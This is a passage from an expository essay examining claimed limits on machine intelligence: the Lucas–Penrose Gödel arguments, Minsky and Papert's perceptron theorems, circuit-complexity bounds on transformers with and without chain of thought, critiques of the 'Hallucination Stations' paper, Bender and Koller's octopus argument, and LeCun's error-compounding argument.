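where g is the number of that same sentence. Suppose that F proves G(F). Then some particular number n codes the proof. F contains enough arithmetic to check this, so it also proves that n codes a proof of sentence g, which contradicts G(F). F is therefore inconsistent. It follows that if F is consistent, it does not prove G(F). That is exactly what G(F) states, so G(F) is true.

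### From the theorem to the mind

The Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, argued from this theorem that minds are not machines, and Penrose later developed the argument. It runs as follows:

1. Suppose that some machine can establish exactly the arithmetical truths that human mathematicians can.
2. The machine has a limited number of built-in assumptions and types of operation. If we write the assumptions down as axioms and the operations as rules, whatever the machine can establish is a theorem of a formal system F.
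3. F cannot prove G(F), so the machine cannot establish it.
4. We can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that G(F) is true.
5. We can therefore establish something that the machine cannot, which contradicts the supposition.

An engineer could give the machine G(F) as a new axiom, but the enlarged system would have a Gödel sentence of its own. The same is true of a machine that keeps adding such sentences automatically, because it does so by some definite rule. Alan Turing had objected that a person might beat one machine in this way but never all machines at once. Lucas replied that anyone who thinks the mind is a machine must say which machine it is, and that Lucas himself has to beat only that one.

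### Knowing that F is consistent

The fourth step is the weakest. Gödel's reasoning shows only that if F is consistent, then G(F) is true. F can prove this conditional statement too, so it gives the person no advantage over the machine. To conclude that G(F) is true, the person has to know that F is consistent. F can't prove its own consistency, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, because it could then combine that proof with the conditional statement to prove G(F).

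Mathematicians are confident that ordinary arithmetic is consistent, but they have been wrong about other systems. Gottlob Frege thought his formal theory of sets was sound, but Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in it in 1901. Anyone who had applied Lucas's argument to that theory would have declared its Gödel sentence true. The sentence was false, because it is true only if the system can't prove it, and an inconsistent system proves every sentence.

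Lucas knew that people contradict themselves, but he regarded their contradictions as mistakes, like the occasional malfunctions of a machine. An inconsistent system would assert anything, while people withdraw one of two conflicting statements once they notice the conflict. He concluded that a mind may reasonably assert its own consistency. Lucas describes well how people treat contradictions, but they can be determined to remove errors without knowing that none are left. His argument also requires knowing that a particular formal system, perhaps an enormously complicated one, is consistent, and general confidence in one's own reasoning is not enough for that.

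The philosopher Hilary Putnam (1995) pressed this point in his review of *Shadows of the Mind*, where he wrote that Lucas had confused two statements. The first is the everyday statement that mathematicians' methods are consistent. The second is the very complex mathematical statement that would result from applying Gödel's theorem to a complete formal version of those methods. A person may have good reason to believe the first without recognising that the second amounts to the same thing.

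Penrose's conclusion was more careful than Lucas's. He held that mathematicians do not rely on any "knowably sound algorithm", meaning one that can be known to yield only truths. Putnam accepted this on reasonable assumptions, but pointed out that mathematicians might still be using an algorithm that nobody can know to be sound. He imagined a program as long as the New York telephone book that might produce exactly the rules mathematicians can recognise as valid, although nobody could understand it well enough to see that it did.

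Penrose (1996), in a reply to his critics, called such an algorithm possible but very implausible. Our remote ancestors had no use for advanced mathematics, so he doubted that natural selection would have produced an algorithm so good at it. He thought selection had instead favoured a general ability to understand. But that ability might itself be computational, and his argument can't assume that it isn't. He added that if a robot acquired its ability by learning, people could at least know the learning procedure. But they could know the procedure without knowing that the robot's results are all true.

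Putnam also criticizes how Penrose deals with mistakes. Penrose says that mathematicians correct their errors. Putnam replies that a program simulating them must then be able to revise its answers, and that Gödel's theorem does not apply to such programs. For example, a program could start with the verdict that every other program runs forever, and withdraw that verdict for any program that stops. It would eventually be right about each program, although there would be no general way to tell which of its remaining verdicts were final. Its settled verdicts are not the theorems of any formal system.

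*Shadows of the Mind* also contains a second argument, which Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, found much more interesting than the first. It starts by supposing "I am F", meaning that F captures every method of proof open to people. Then F is sound, and so is F′, the system that adds "I am F" to F. The Gödel sentence G(F′) must therefore be true, and F′ cannot prove it. But I have just derived G(F′) by reasoning from "I am F", and F′ was meant to capture all such reasoning, so I am not F.

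According to Penrose, Chalmers objected that the contradiction comes from a reasoner's trust in its own soundness, and would arise even if the reasoner were not a computer. Penrose answered that this trust is harmless if it covers only statements that particular programs never halt. That restriction may well make the trust consistent, but it is less clear that the argument survives it, because "I am F" does not state that a program never halts.

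The logician Solomon Feferman agreed with Penrose that a computational model of the mind was extremely implausible. He found several technical errors in Penrose's book but didn't think they affected the main argument. He objected instead that the argument gave him no additional reason for the view they shared. Penrose suggested that we know a system is sound by seeing that its axioms are true of the things they describe. Feferman replied that logicians can also support a system's consistency by reducing it to that of another system they trust more. He added that philosophers dispute whether the axioms of set theory describe anything definite.

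Feferman also quoted Gödel's more cautious conclusion, in a 1951 lecture, that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine or some problems about whole-number solutions of equations are absolutely unsolvable. Lucas and Penrose needed to rule out the second possibility, which the incompleteness theorems don't do.

### Physics that no program could follow

Penrose believes the brain obeys the laws of physics. If mathematicians do something that no program can do, those laws must include a non-computable process, whose outcome no Turing machine could calculate. He expects this process to be part of a future theory that unites quantum mechanics with Einstein's theory of gravity. In quantum mechanics, a particle can be in a combination of several states at once. Penrose thinks such combinations are unstable when they involve enough mass, and collapse into a single state without anyone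 measuring them. In his view, no computation could determine which state results.

Penrose and Stuart Hameroff of the University of Arizona suggested that these collapses occur in microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside cells, and alter the strength of connections between nerve cells. Penrose acknowledged that nobody had discovered the theory yet, and that his reasons for expecting it to be non-computable were far from conclusive. He also called it a fundamental problem to explain how a delicate quantum state could spread from one nerve cell to another.

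In an interview with Patel in *The ascendancy of man* (1995), Penrose said that people who knew how to harness this physics could in principle build a genuinely intelligent device, perhaps even a non-biological one, but that "it certainly is not going to be via computing". The computer scientist John McCarthy summarised Penrose's claim as saying that nobody can construct artificial minds "without new physics" (*Awareness and Understanding in Computer Programs*, 1995).

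Penrose concluded that the missing physics must go beyond even an "oracle", an imaginary device that correctly answers every question about whether an ordinary program halts. A computer that could consult an oracle could do things that no Turing machine can, but it couldn't settle the same question about computers with oracles, so a version of Gödel's argument would apply to it too. For the same reason, he concluded that the physics must also go beyond a long series of stronger oracles. Alternatively, the argument may prove too much. If it rules out almost any mechanism that someone can describe exactly, the fault may lie in the assumption that people can always see that the mechanism is sound.

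### Two different bounds

| | Searle | Penrose |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | understanding | understanding, and behaviour that depends on it |
| Means excluded | running a program, by itself | any computation |
| Could a program behave just like a person? | yes, for all the argument shows | no |
| Means left open | a device with the brain's causal powers | a device that uses non-computable physics |

Penrose took a greater risk than Searle because he made a claim about performance. He wrote in 1996 that if a computer lacked understanding, sensitive questioning would eventually reveal it. He also didn't believe that a computer-controlled robot could hold the fluent, intelligent-sounding conversation he had written for one in his book. Language models now hold conversations of that kind, so he was wrong about fluency. His claim about questioning is harder to refute because "eventually" sets no deadline.

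Searle's argument would require an extra premise to show that nobody can build a machine that understands, namely that an artificial device can have no mental powers except those its program gives it. Searle rejected that premise. Penrose's argument would require the premise that nobody could ever build a device that uses the brain's non-computable physics. He rejected this too, and anyone who accepts it has to explain why engineers could never use a process that, on Penrose's account, every human brain already uses. Neither argument could show that nothing can produce understanding, because people understand things.

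Lucas similarly allowed that a sufficiently complicated construction of valves and relays might begin to have a mind of its own, but he said it would then no longer be a machine "within the meaning of the act". He held that any system able to answer its own Gödel question was by definition not a Turing machine. Defining the terms this way makes it true that no machine has a mind, but it places no limit on what people can build.

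### Machine proofs and mathematical insight

Gödel showed that each consistent formal system leaves some sentences unproved, but not that the famous open problems are among them. A machine proof of one of those problems therefore doesn't bear on his theorem. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that Alpöge and the AI model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines of Lean. Lean is a formal system too, so if it is consistent, it still can't prove its own Gödel sentence. A machine could prove that sentence in a stronger system, as a mathematician would.

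Such proofs also do not refute Lucas, who thought machines might outdo people in nearly every respect. His argument needed only one sentence that the machine could not establish, which he admitted was rather trivial. For the same reason, a machine's failure to prove the Riemann hypothesis would not have supported his argument.

The proofs do count against the broader and more popular claim that machines will never prove deep theorems because they lack insight. Feferman wrote that mathematicians find proofs through a combination of "heuristic reasoning, insight and inspiration" for which there are no general rules, and that machines cannot share this understanding. A program running on digital computers has now helped to find a proof that mathematicians had sought since 1859. Either the program has something that serves the same function as insight, or finding such a proof doesn't require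 insight.

Some mathematicians and philosophers have responded by asking for more than a correct proof. De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a real proof must be intelligible and give people insight, and that the AI proofs don't meet this standard. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, expects people to remember the proof as the moment they realised AI had overtaken them in arguably the hardest kind of mental work. The two views are compatible if Yates is judging performance and De Toffoli and Duede are asking what people can learn from the result.

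De Toffoli and Duede's goal also differs from Searle's, because it concerns the reader's understanding rather than the machine's. A program could meet their standard by writing a clear explanation that mathematicians learned from. According to Searle's argument, running that program would still not be enough for the machine to understand what it had written.

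## Limits proved for perceptrons and transformers

Searle and Penrose made claims about every computer program, while mathematicians have proved narrower limits on particular kinds of neural network. A network's architecture is the number of layers of units it has and which units feed into which. Training changes only the weights on the connections, so a theorem about an architecture can cover every possible setting of the weights, including those that training would never find. The best-known theorems of this kind concern the perceptron, a device from the 1950s, and the transformer, the architecture of nearly all current language models. The theorems are sound, but people have used them to dismiss machines that the proofs do not cover.

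### How a perceptron decides

Frank Rosenblatt's Mark I perceptron had its first public demonstration in June 1960. According to *The Perceptron's Fall*, it reportedly recognised the 26 letters of the alphabet after about 40 exposures to each. Minsky and Papert (1969), in *Perceptrons*, analysed an idealised version of the device. (Marvin Minsky ran MIT's artificial intelligence laboratory with Papert.)

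Their perceptron looks at a picture X made of black and white squares. It applies a set of small tests, φ₁ to φₙ, each of which gives 1 or 0. It multiplies each result by a weight, adds everything up, and answers "yes" if the total exceeds a threshold θ:

a₁φ₁(X) + a₂φ₂(X) + … + aₙφₙ(X) > θ.

The builder chooses the tests, and learning adjusts only the weights and the threshold. In one of the book's examples, a seesaw has seven evenly spaced points, some of which hold a pebble. Test i checks whether point i holds a pebble, and its weight is i − 4. With a threshold of 0, the perceptron outputs "yes" exactly when the seesaw tips to the right.

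With no restriction on its tests, a perceptron could compute anything, because a single test could compute the whole answer. Minsky and Papert therefore classified perceptrons by their order, the largest number of squares that any single test looks at. Some properties of a whole figure have a low order. A figure is not convex exactly when some point between two of its points lies outside it. Tests that look at three points each can detect this, so convexity has an order of at most 3.

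### Exclusive-or

The exclusive-or of two inputs is "yes" when exactly one of them is 1. A perceptron of order 1 can test x and y only separately, with weights a and b, so it has to satisfy four inequalities:

| x | y | Correct answer | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | no | 0 ≤ θ |
| 1 | 0 | yes | a > θ |
| 0 | 1 | yes | b > θ |
| 1 | 1 | no | a + b ≤ θ |

Adding the two middle requirements gives a + b > 2θ. Since θ is not negative, 2θ is at least θ, so a + b > θ, which contradicts the last row. No weights satisfy all four requirements, so training cannot find any.

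A hidden layer, which sits between the inputs and the output, solves the problem. One hidden unit fires when x + y > 0.5, which means at least one input is active. Another fires when x + y > 1.5, which means both are. The output is "yes" when the first unit's value minus the second's exceeds 0.5. This difference is 1 when exactly one input is active and 0 otherwise. Researchers had known since the 1940s that networks of such units can compute any function of yes-or-no inputs.

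### Parity and connectedness

Parity is the problem of deciding whether the number of black squares is odd, so exclusive-or is parity for two squares. Minsky and Papert proved that parity for n squares has order n, which means that at least one test must cover all n squares. *Minsky and Papert's Analysis*, a set of university course notes, calls this the most important result in the book.

To see why it holds, suppose that a perceptron of order k computes parity. Any test on k squares is equivalent to a weighted sum of simpler tests, each checking whether some set of at most k squares is entirely black. Parity depends only on how many squares are black, so we can average the perceptron over all rearrangements of the squares and the result still computes parity. After averaging, all tests on sets of the same size have the same weight. If m squares are black, there are m(m − 1)/2 entirely black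 pairs, the number of black triples is a cubic in m, and so on, so the total is a polynomial in m of degree at most k. As m goes from 0 to n, the correct answer changes n times, so the polynomial must cross the threshold n times. A polynomial of degree k can do so at most k times, so k must be at least n.

The other famous result concerns connectedness, or whether a figure is all in one piece. One example has three long horizontal bars, one above another. At each end, a short upright joins the middle bar to either the top bar or the bottom one. If both uprights go to the same outer bar, the other outer bar is loose. The figure is connected only when one upright goes to the top bar and the other goes to the bottom bar.

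Now suppose that no test is wide enough to cover both ends. Moving the left upright then changes the perceptron's total by a fixed amount L, wherever the right upright is, and moving the right one likewise changes it by R. With both uprights at the top, let T be the total minus the threshold. The figure is in two pieces, so T cannot be positive. Either move alone connects the figure, so T + L and T + R must both be positive. Since T is not positive, R must be, and so T + L + R is positive too. But making both moves leaves the figure in two pieces, so the perceptron wrongly classifies it as connected. This is the exclusive-or contradiction again, with the two ends as the inputs.

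Minsky and Papert extended the result to tests that may look at scattered squares. On a grid of 100 by 100 squares whose opposite edges join up, a perceptron for connectedness needs tests that each look at many hundreds of squares. An ordinary program solves the same problem easily. It starts at one black square, marks the black squares that touch it, then those that touch them, and so on, and finally checks whether any black squares are unmarked. This works because the program can use each result to decide where to look next, while a perceptron does all its tests independently. Both theorems are therefore operation-bounded claims about machines that add up the results of many limited tests in one step.

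### The judgement about many layers

The book also describes "Gamba perceptrons", in which each test is a perceptron of order 1 that looks at the whole picture. In modern terms, this is a network with one hidden layer. The theorems about order do not limit it. For example, it can compute parity with n hidden units if unit i fires when at least i squares are black and the output weights alternate between +1 and −1. The total is then 1 when the number of black squares is odd and 0 when it is even.

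In the last chapter, Minsky and Papert nevertheless gave their intuitive judgement that extending perceptrons to many layers would be "sterile", and said that confirming or rejecting this judgement was an important research problem. In a 1971 report to their funders, they wrote that almost nothing was known about what Gamba machines could compute, but that they believed such machines could do little more than a low-order perceptron. Parity shows that this was too pessimistic about what these networks can represent.

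Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, distinguishes two readings of Minsky and Papert's *Perceptrons*. The first is the proved result that single-layer perceptrons cannot represent certain functions. The second is that even networks with several layers cannot represent complicated functions at any practical size, which nobody proved.

Minsky and Papert had stronger grounds for their doubts about learning. Rosenblatt's group had shown that if suitable weights exist, a single-layer perceptron will eventually find them by correcting its errors. Minsky and Papert pointed out that a machine with finitely many settings would also find them eventually by trying every one. The time learning takes matters more, and in some cases it grows faster than exponentially with the size of the picture. The weights can also become so large that, for some patterns, storing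 them takes more memory than storing every figure that fits the pattern. Learning was even harder with hidden layers, because the learning rule gave no way to tell which hidden unit was responsible for a wrong output.

Backpropagation solved that problem. Several people had found versions of it before David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made it widely known in 1986. They replaced the all-or-nothing threshold with a smooth curve, so that a small change in any weight makes a small change in the output. The method then uses calculus to work back through the layers from the error at the output, finding how much each weight contributed, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. Their networks learned exclusive-or and parity, and they wrote that the 1969 pessimism about learning in many layers had been misplaced.

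Backpropagation has no general guarantee of finding the right weights. In the 1988 expanded edition of *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Papert replied that little of significance had changed since 1969 and predicted that such methods would fail on large problems. That prediction was wrong, since AlphaGo's networks and all the leading language models were trained with backpropagation, but the theorems about order still hold.

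### Did the book end the research?

According to the popular story, the book ended research on neural networks for almost twenty years. *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991) draws on interviews with US researchers and describes a controversy that was settled against neural networks in the late 1960s and reopened in the late 1980s. According to what Olazaran calls the "official interpretation", the debate had shown that neural networks had to be abandoned. A 1996 article on the controversy attributes the success of this interpretation to the rise of symbolic AI, which was becoming an established field with its own funding and authority. Researchers who worked on the problem interpreted the results differently from one another.

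The thesis also adopts a more general principle from the sociology of science, that people can in principle reinterpret any result without limit. This is hard to accept for a theorem. The researchers who reopened the controversy disputed what the parity result implied about networks with hidden layers, which the proof had never covered, but they did not dispute that parity has order n. An early reviewer, H. D. Block, had already complained that the book dealt with a severely limited class of machines.

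How much the book contributed to the fall in funding is still disputed. It could have had an influence before publication, since drafts were circulating by the mid-1960s. But the field was already in trouble. In their introduction, Minsky and Papert estimated that perhaps a hundred groups had experimented with such machines, and called the results "generally disappointing". The machines did well on very simple problems and much worse on harder ones, and making them bigger usually did not help. Symbolic AI also had a much richer sponsor in ARPA, the US defence research agency, and Rosenblatt died in 1971. Minsky and Papert later blamed the decline on the lack of a better learning rule, not on their book. They weren't neutral, since they had admitted to a "somewhat therapeutic compulsion" to dispel what they saw as a misconception. The book probably hastened a decline already under way and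 gave funders a respectable reason to stop paying.

In *One AI or Many?*, Papert (1988) told readers of the journal *Dædalus* that they might be astonished by how many authors in that issue wrote about divisions in AI, and especially about the return of neural networks. The issue also included the Dreyfus brothers' essay.

### One pass through a transformer

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each into a list of numbers. A transformer sends these lists through a series of layers. In each layer, it compares every position with the earlier ones and mixes in information from those that seem relevant, a step called attention. It then puts each result through a small network. Each layer processes all positions at once. After the last layer, the model chooses the next token, adds it to the text and starts again.

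A transformer has a fixed number of layers. A model with 28 layers goes through 28 rounds to choose a token, whether the prompt is ten tokens long or a hundred thousand. A longer prompt only adds work to each round. The fixed number of rounds matters when each step of a task depends on the one before. Suppose that a prompt describes a thousand numbered boxes, each containing the number of another box, and asks which box you reach after following the numbers 500 times. The obvious method takes 500 rounds, because you have to open each box to learn which one to open next.

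Some problems that look sequential have a shortcut. Adding 500 numbers one at a time takes 499 rounds, but adding them in pairs, with all the pairs added at once, and then pairing the sums in the same way until one remains takes only nine. Theorists therefore ask which problems have shortcuts that fit into a fixed number of rounds, however long the input is.

Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) collect the answers, which use the theory of circuits, in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*. A circuit is a network of logic gates, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. The class TC0 contains the problems that circuits of some fixed depth can solve with four kinds of gate: "not", "and", "or" and "majority", which outputs 1 when most of its inputs are 1. The number of gates may grow with the input length n, but no faster than some fixed power of n.

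If a transformer stores its numbers with a precision proportional to log n bits, where n is the input length, everything it can decide in a single pass is in TC0. To prove this, researchers replace each operation in a layer with a small circuit and join these circuits together. Averaging over n positions is the step that requires majority gates. The depth of the combined circuit does not grow with the input because the number of layers is fixed. If the precision also stays fixed as inputs get longer, the limit is a weaker class, AC0, which has no majority gates.

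TC0 includes multiplication, and also parity, which no perceptron of low order can compute. Every problem in TC0 can be solved in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of n. Most theorists believe that many polynomial-time problems lie outside TC0, but as of August 2026 no one had proved whether the two classes are the same. The claim that no transformer can follow the boxes in a single pass for lists of every length therefore depends on an unproved belief.

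One limit on single passes does not depend on it. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (Kurtulush, 2026) describes a 2024 theorem by Chen, Peng and Wu that a transformer with L layers cannot carry out a certain chain of L dependent steps if the prompt is long enough. For one model with 28 layers, the number of tokens required has more than 10³⁴ digits, so the theorem rules out nothing that anyone could try on that model.

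### Writing before answering

Most current models write out intermediate steps, a chain of thought, before they answer. Each token they write brings another pass through all the layers, and later passes can read what earlier ones produced. In the results that Kolaitis and Sengupta collect, what a transformer can decide depends on how much it may write:

| Tokens written before the answer, for input length n | What the transformer can decide |
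|---|---|
| none, or about log n | only problems in TC0 |
| about n | every problem solvable in linear time, and none that needs more than about n² steps |
| up to a fixed power of n | exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time |
| no limit | anything a Turing machine can |

These results assume about log n bits of precision. The results for linear and polynomial length also use a simplified form of attention that averages over the positions with the highest score.

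The proofs show how a transformer can imitate a Turing machine by using the text it writes as the tape. Each token records one step of the machine, giving its new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction its head moved. To take the next step, the transformer needs the symbol now under the head. It adds up all the past moves to find the head's current position, then looks back to the last time the head was there and reads the symbol written at that step. A real model has a limited context window, so, like any real computer, it cannot imitate every Turing machine to the end.

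The limit for one pass is therefore an operation-bounded claim, and the same network can exceed it by generating tokens and reading them back. How much this helps depends on what the tokens contain. In *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) proved that adding blank tokens to the input, up to a fixed power of n, lets a transformer solve exactly the problems in TC0. The blank tokens allow more parallel computation but add no sequential steps. If the transformer also repeats some of its layers, with the number of repetitions growing like log n, it can decide whether a graph is connected, which theorists believe no fixed number of layers can do.

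Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, studied an idealised transformer in which each attention unit, or "head", attends to a single position. They proved that a chain of thought for computing the parity of N bits must grow in proportion to N. If the chain is much shorter than the input, some of the bits can be fixed so that they draw every head's attention away from the rest. The transformer's answer then doesn't depend on the remaining bits, even though changing any one of them changes the parity. They proved similar bounds for multiplication, for finding a median and for deciding whether one point in a network can be reached from another.

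The simplest chain of thought for parity, which records after each bit whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even, is thus about as short as possible for this kind of transformer. Amiri and colleagues trained transformers on shortened versions of this chain, using strings of up to 500 bits. The models still succeeded when the chain recorded only every third step, but generally failed when it recorded fewer.

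### Representing a solution and learning it

These theorems are about whether suitable weights exist, not whether training finds them. Researchers have worked out weights that let some transformers with ordinary attention compute parity in a single pass. Yet transformers trained on examples consistently fail to learn parity for long inputs unless they also see the intermediate steps. Hahn and Rofin, cited by Amiri and colleagues, attribute this failure to the fact that changing any single bit changes the answer. A transformer can represent such a function only with very finely balanced weights, and a slight change to them ruins the result, so training rarely finds them.

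Boman (2026) warns in *Localising Errors in Language Model Inference* that a proof that an architecture can do something does not show that a trained model has learned to do it, and that a model's failure does not show that its architecture is incapable. For example, a language model could count the letters in a word by storing how many times each letter occurs in each token of its finite vocabulary and adding up the numbers. This contradicts the common claim that language models cannot count letters because they receive tokens instead. A model that miscounts has not learned to do this reliably.

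The same caution applies to experiments. Kurtulush tested three models with and without room to write out their steps. On school mathematics problems, the smallest model answered 23% correctly when it had to reply at once and 91% when it could write first. Across all three models and two mathematics tests, the gain was between 54 and 68 percentage points. On two multiple-choice tests, mostly of knowledge, it was less than 5 points. These results are consistent with single passes being bad at long chains of steps. But the school problems take only two to eight steps, and no theorem about ever-longer inputs rules out solving problems of that size in one pass. The experiment shows what these models had learned to do without writing, which may be much less than their architecture allows.

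### From one pass to every agent

Sikka and Sikka (2025), in *Hallucination Stations*, drew a far broader conclusion from the limits of a single pass. They reason that for a prompt of N tokens, each represented by d numbers, attention takes on the order of N² × d operations, whatever the prompt asks. Some tasks need more. They conclude that if a prompt contains a task of complexity n³ or higher, where n is less than N, a language model or an agent built on one "will unavoidably hallucinate". They add that agents cannot in general check each other's work on such tasks.

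The amount of computation Sikka and Sikka describe is for one pass, and a model makes a separate pass for each token it writes, as they note. If the answer can grow with the prompt, so can the number of passes. The results on chain of thought show that transformers can solve every polynomial-time problem this way, including those that take n³ steps. Sikka and Sikka's theorem is therefore false as stated, although it would be roughly right for a model that had to answer in a single token.

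The paper's examples also have problems. One task is to list every string of k symbols from a given set, which takes exponential time because the number of strings grows exponentially with k. The paper wrongly applies the same limit to counting the strings. For two symbols and k = 10, the count is 2¹⁰, or 1,024, which takes only a few multiplications to compute.

Another example is multiplying two n-by-n matrices, which takes n³ multiplications by the schoolbook method. The prompt has to contain both matrices, so N is at least 2n². That makes n³ smaller than N², so the task fits within the paper's limit. Strassen also showed in 1969 that the schoolbook method is not the fastest. Sikka and Sikka prove the theorem using a classic result that some problems can be solved in n³ steps but not in n². That result does not show that every problem with a known n³ method is impossible to solve in n²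 steps.

The paper's example of a checking task is the travelling salesperson problem, where the task is to confirm that a route through a set of cities is the shortest. With 20 cities, there are about 6 × 10¹⁶ routes to compare if the checker uses no shortcuts, as the paper specifies. A standard method from the 1960s needs only about 400 million steps. With many more cities, the problem becomes very hard for every computer program, not just for language models. Many other answers are far easier to check than to find. For instance, Lean can check a proof line by line, however long it took to find.

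Sikka and Sikka also require the model to carry out the full computation, so they count a correct answer reached without it as a hallucination. Their claim that a model will "unavoidably hallucinate" therefore does not mean that its answer will be wrong.

They considered whether reasoning models, which write long chains of thought, might escape the limit, and wrote that "intuitively we don't believe they do". Their first reason is that the basic operation stays the same. This doesn't support their conclusion, because a long computation can consist of very simple steps, as it does in a Turing machine. Their second reason is that models may not have enough tokens for a long computation. This is a real constraint, and the lower bounds for parity support it, but it depends on how many tokens the model's operators are willing to pay for.

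Extending the argument from models to agents requires an exhaustiveness premise, that an agent can compute only what its language model computes in one pass. But agents routinely write and run programs, which can take as many steps as the computer allows. Sikka and Sikka concede much of this near the end, saying that their work is about individual models, that several models together "can obviously achieve higher abilities", and that other researchers are combining models with more rigorous tools. The press coverage was less careful. Landymore, in *AI Agents Are Mathematically Incapable of Doing Functional Work, Paper Finds*, reported that the paper claimed to prove a hard ceiling that agents will never surpass.

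The paper's last example is the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between three pegs. Researchers at Apple had found that reasoning models failed at it as the number of disks increased. A solution for 20 disks takes at least 1,048,575 moves, so a model limited to 100,000 tokens cannot list them all, but it can write a program of a few lines that lists them.

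## Learning from text and predicting the next word

Theorems about a network's architecture hold whatever data it learns from. Two other well-known arguments concern limits set by that data and by the way a model writes its answers, and neither is an argument that machines cannot match people. The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) that a system trained only on text cannot learn what the text means. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, argues that a model that writes one token at a time will almost certainly go wrong in a long answer.

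### The octopus on the cable

*To Dissect an Octopus* recounts that Bender and Koller's paper followed a long Twitter dispute in 2018 over whether anything can learn meaning from form alone. Bender and Koller defined form as the observable side of language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file, and meaning as the relation between those forms and something outside language, above all what a speaker intends to communicate. They treated this relation as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is the intention behind it, so a system that receives only expressions is never given a complete pair.

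In one thought experiment, two English speakers are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and starts out knowing no English, but it is so good at finding patterns that it learns to predict one islander's replies to the other. One day it cuts the cable and answers in that islander's place.

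The octopus handles small talk well. When the other islander sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks for comments, vague praise is enough. Then a bear attacks, and the islander asks how to fight it off with some sticks. Bender and Koller thought the octopus would have no useful advice, because it can't connect the words "bear" and "stick" with any objects and so can't reason about a new situation.

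Bender and Koller concluded that predicting text "cannot in principle lead to learning of meaning", since the training data contains only form. This claim is operation-bounded because it covers only training on form alone. As Guerzhoy notes, they left open that a model might learn meaning from pictures paired with words, or from code paired with its expected outputs.

Code makes the boundary between form and meaning hard to draw. Bender and Koller saw no reason to expect a learner that had read countless programs, but never their outputs, to work out what a program does. Expected outputs might teach it, but they are text too, since what a program does, unlike a coconut, can be written down. The web is full of programs next to their results and sums next to their answers, so on some subjects a model that reads only the web already receives more than form in Bender and Koller's sense.

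### Meaning and maps inside the text

Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, dispute Bender and Koller's definition of meaning. They argue that much of a word's meaning lies in how the concept relates to other concepts. Many people who understand the word "mortgage" could not point to one, but they know that it is a loan secured by a house, which the lender may take if the borrower stops paying. Text contains many such relations. The argument is persuasive for "mortgage" but less so for "red", because knowing which other words go with "red" seems to leave something out. At most, it shows that a text-trained system can learn part of what people call meaning, but even that would contradict Bender and Koller's claim that such a system can learn none.

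Other researchers have looked inside models for evidence that they recover facts about the world behind the text. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer on lists of moves in the board game Othello. The model received only a token for each move, with no board or rules, yet it learned to continue games with legal moves almost without error. The team trained a separate small network, called a probe, to read the state of each square from the model's internal activity. The best probes misclassified fewer than 2% of squares. When the researchers altered the internal activity to change the colour of a disc, the model's next moves generally became legal for the altered board, so its moves depended on this information.

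This is strong evidence that predicting a sequence can lead a network to represent what produced it. But an Othello board has only 64 squares, and the moves determine its state exactly. Ordinary text describes a much larger world, incompletely and with errors. A defender of the octopus argument can also say that the researchers, not the model, connected the internal map to a real board. This defender keeps the claim about meaning but gives up the prediction that a system without access to the objects will be unable to reason about them.

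Guerzhoy separates these two parts of Bender and Koller's argument. He treats one as a claim about learnability, that no feasible amount of text is enough for a model to write accurately about the world. He treats the other as a "category error" argument, that predicting text is not the kind of activity that produces meaning, however good the predictions become.

The learnability claim led to a prediction that failed. Bender and Koller gave GPT-2, a language model from 2019, the words "Three plus five equals" and got wrong continuations. They argued that the problem was beyond GPT-2 and "any pure LM". GPT-3, which learned by the same kind of text prediction but was much larger, could do such sums in 2020. Guerzhoy suggests that the mistake may have come from thinking of language models as much simpler programs that string together digits that often appear side by side in their training text.

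The bear example was part of the same prediction that the octopus would be found out. Current models readily give sensible advice about fending off a bear with sticks, but they were trained on far more text than two islanders' messages, including many accounts of bear attacks. None of this refutes the category-error claim, because, like Searle's Chinese room argument, it doesn't depend on how well the system performs.

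### One wrong token in a hundred

LeCun's argument concerns how a model writes. Language models are called autoregressive because each new token depends on the ones before it. Let e be the probability that a token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. The first token is then safe with probability 1 − e. If each later token carries the same risk, two tokens are safe with probability (1 − e)², and n tokens with probability

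P = (1 − e)ⁿ.

For e = 0.01 and n = 1,000, P is about 0.00004, or one chance in 23,000. Miranda (2026) points out in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* that the probability halves about every 70 tokens when e is 1%, and about every 700 when it is 0.1%. Better training can therefore postpone the decline but not prevent it. In slides for a New York University seminar, which PPC Land describes, LeCun concludes that language models "cannot be made factual, non-toxic, etc."

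The algebra is correct, so the argument depends on whether the formula describes real systems. Miranda lists three assumptions: that e is the same at every position, that errors are independent, and that the model can never recover from an error. The independence assumption appears explicitly in the slides. According to *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025), LeCun called it a strong assumption in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, who asked whether models might correct themselves.

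To see how much independence matters, suppose a model never errs on the easier half of its questions and errs on 2% of tokens on the harder half. Its average error rate is still 1%, but the probability that it gets a 1,000-token answer right is now slightly over 50%, because all the errors fall on the harder questions.

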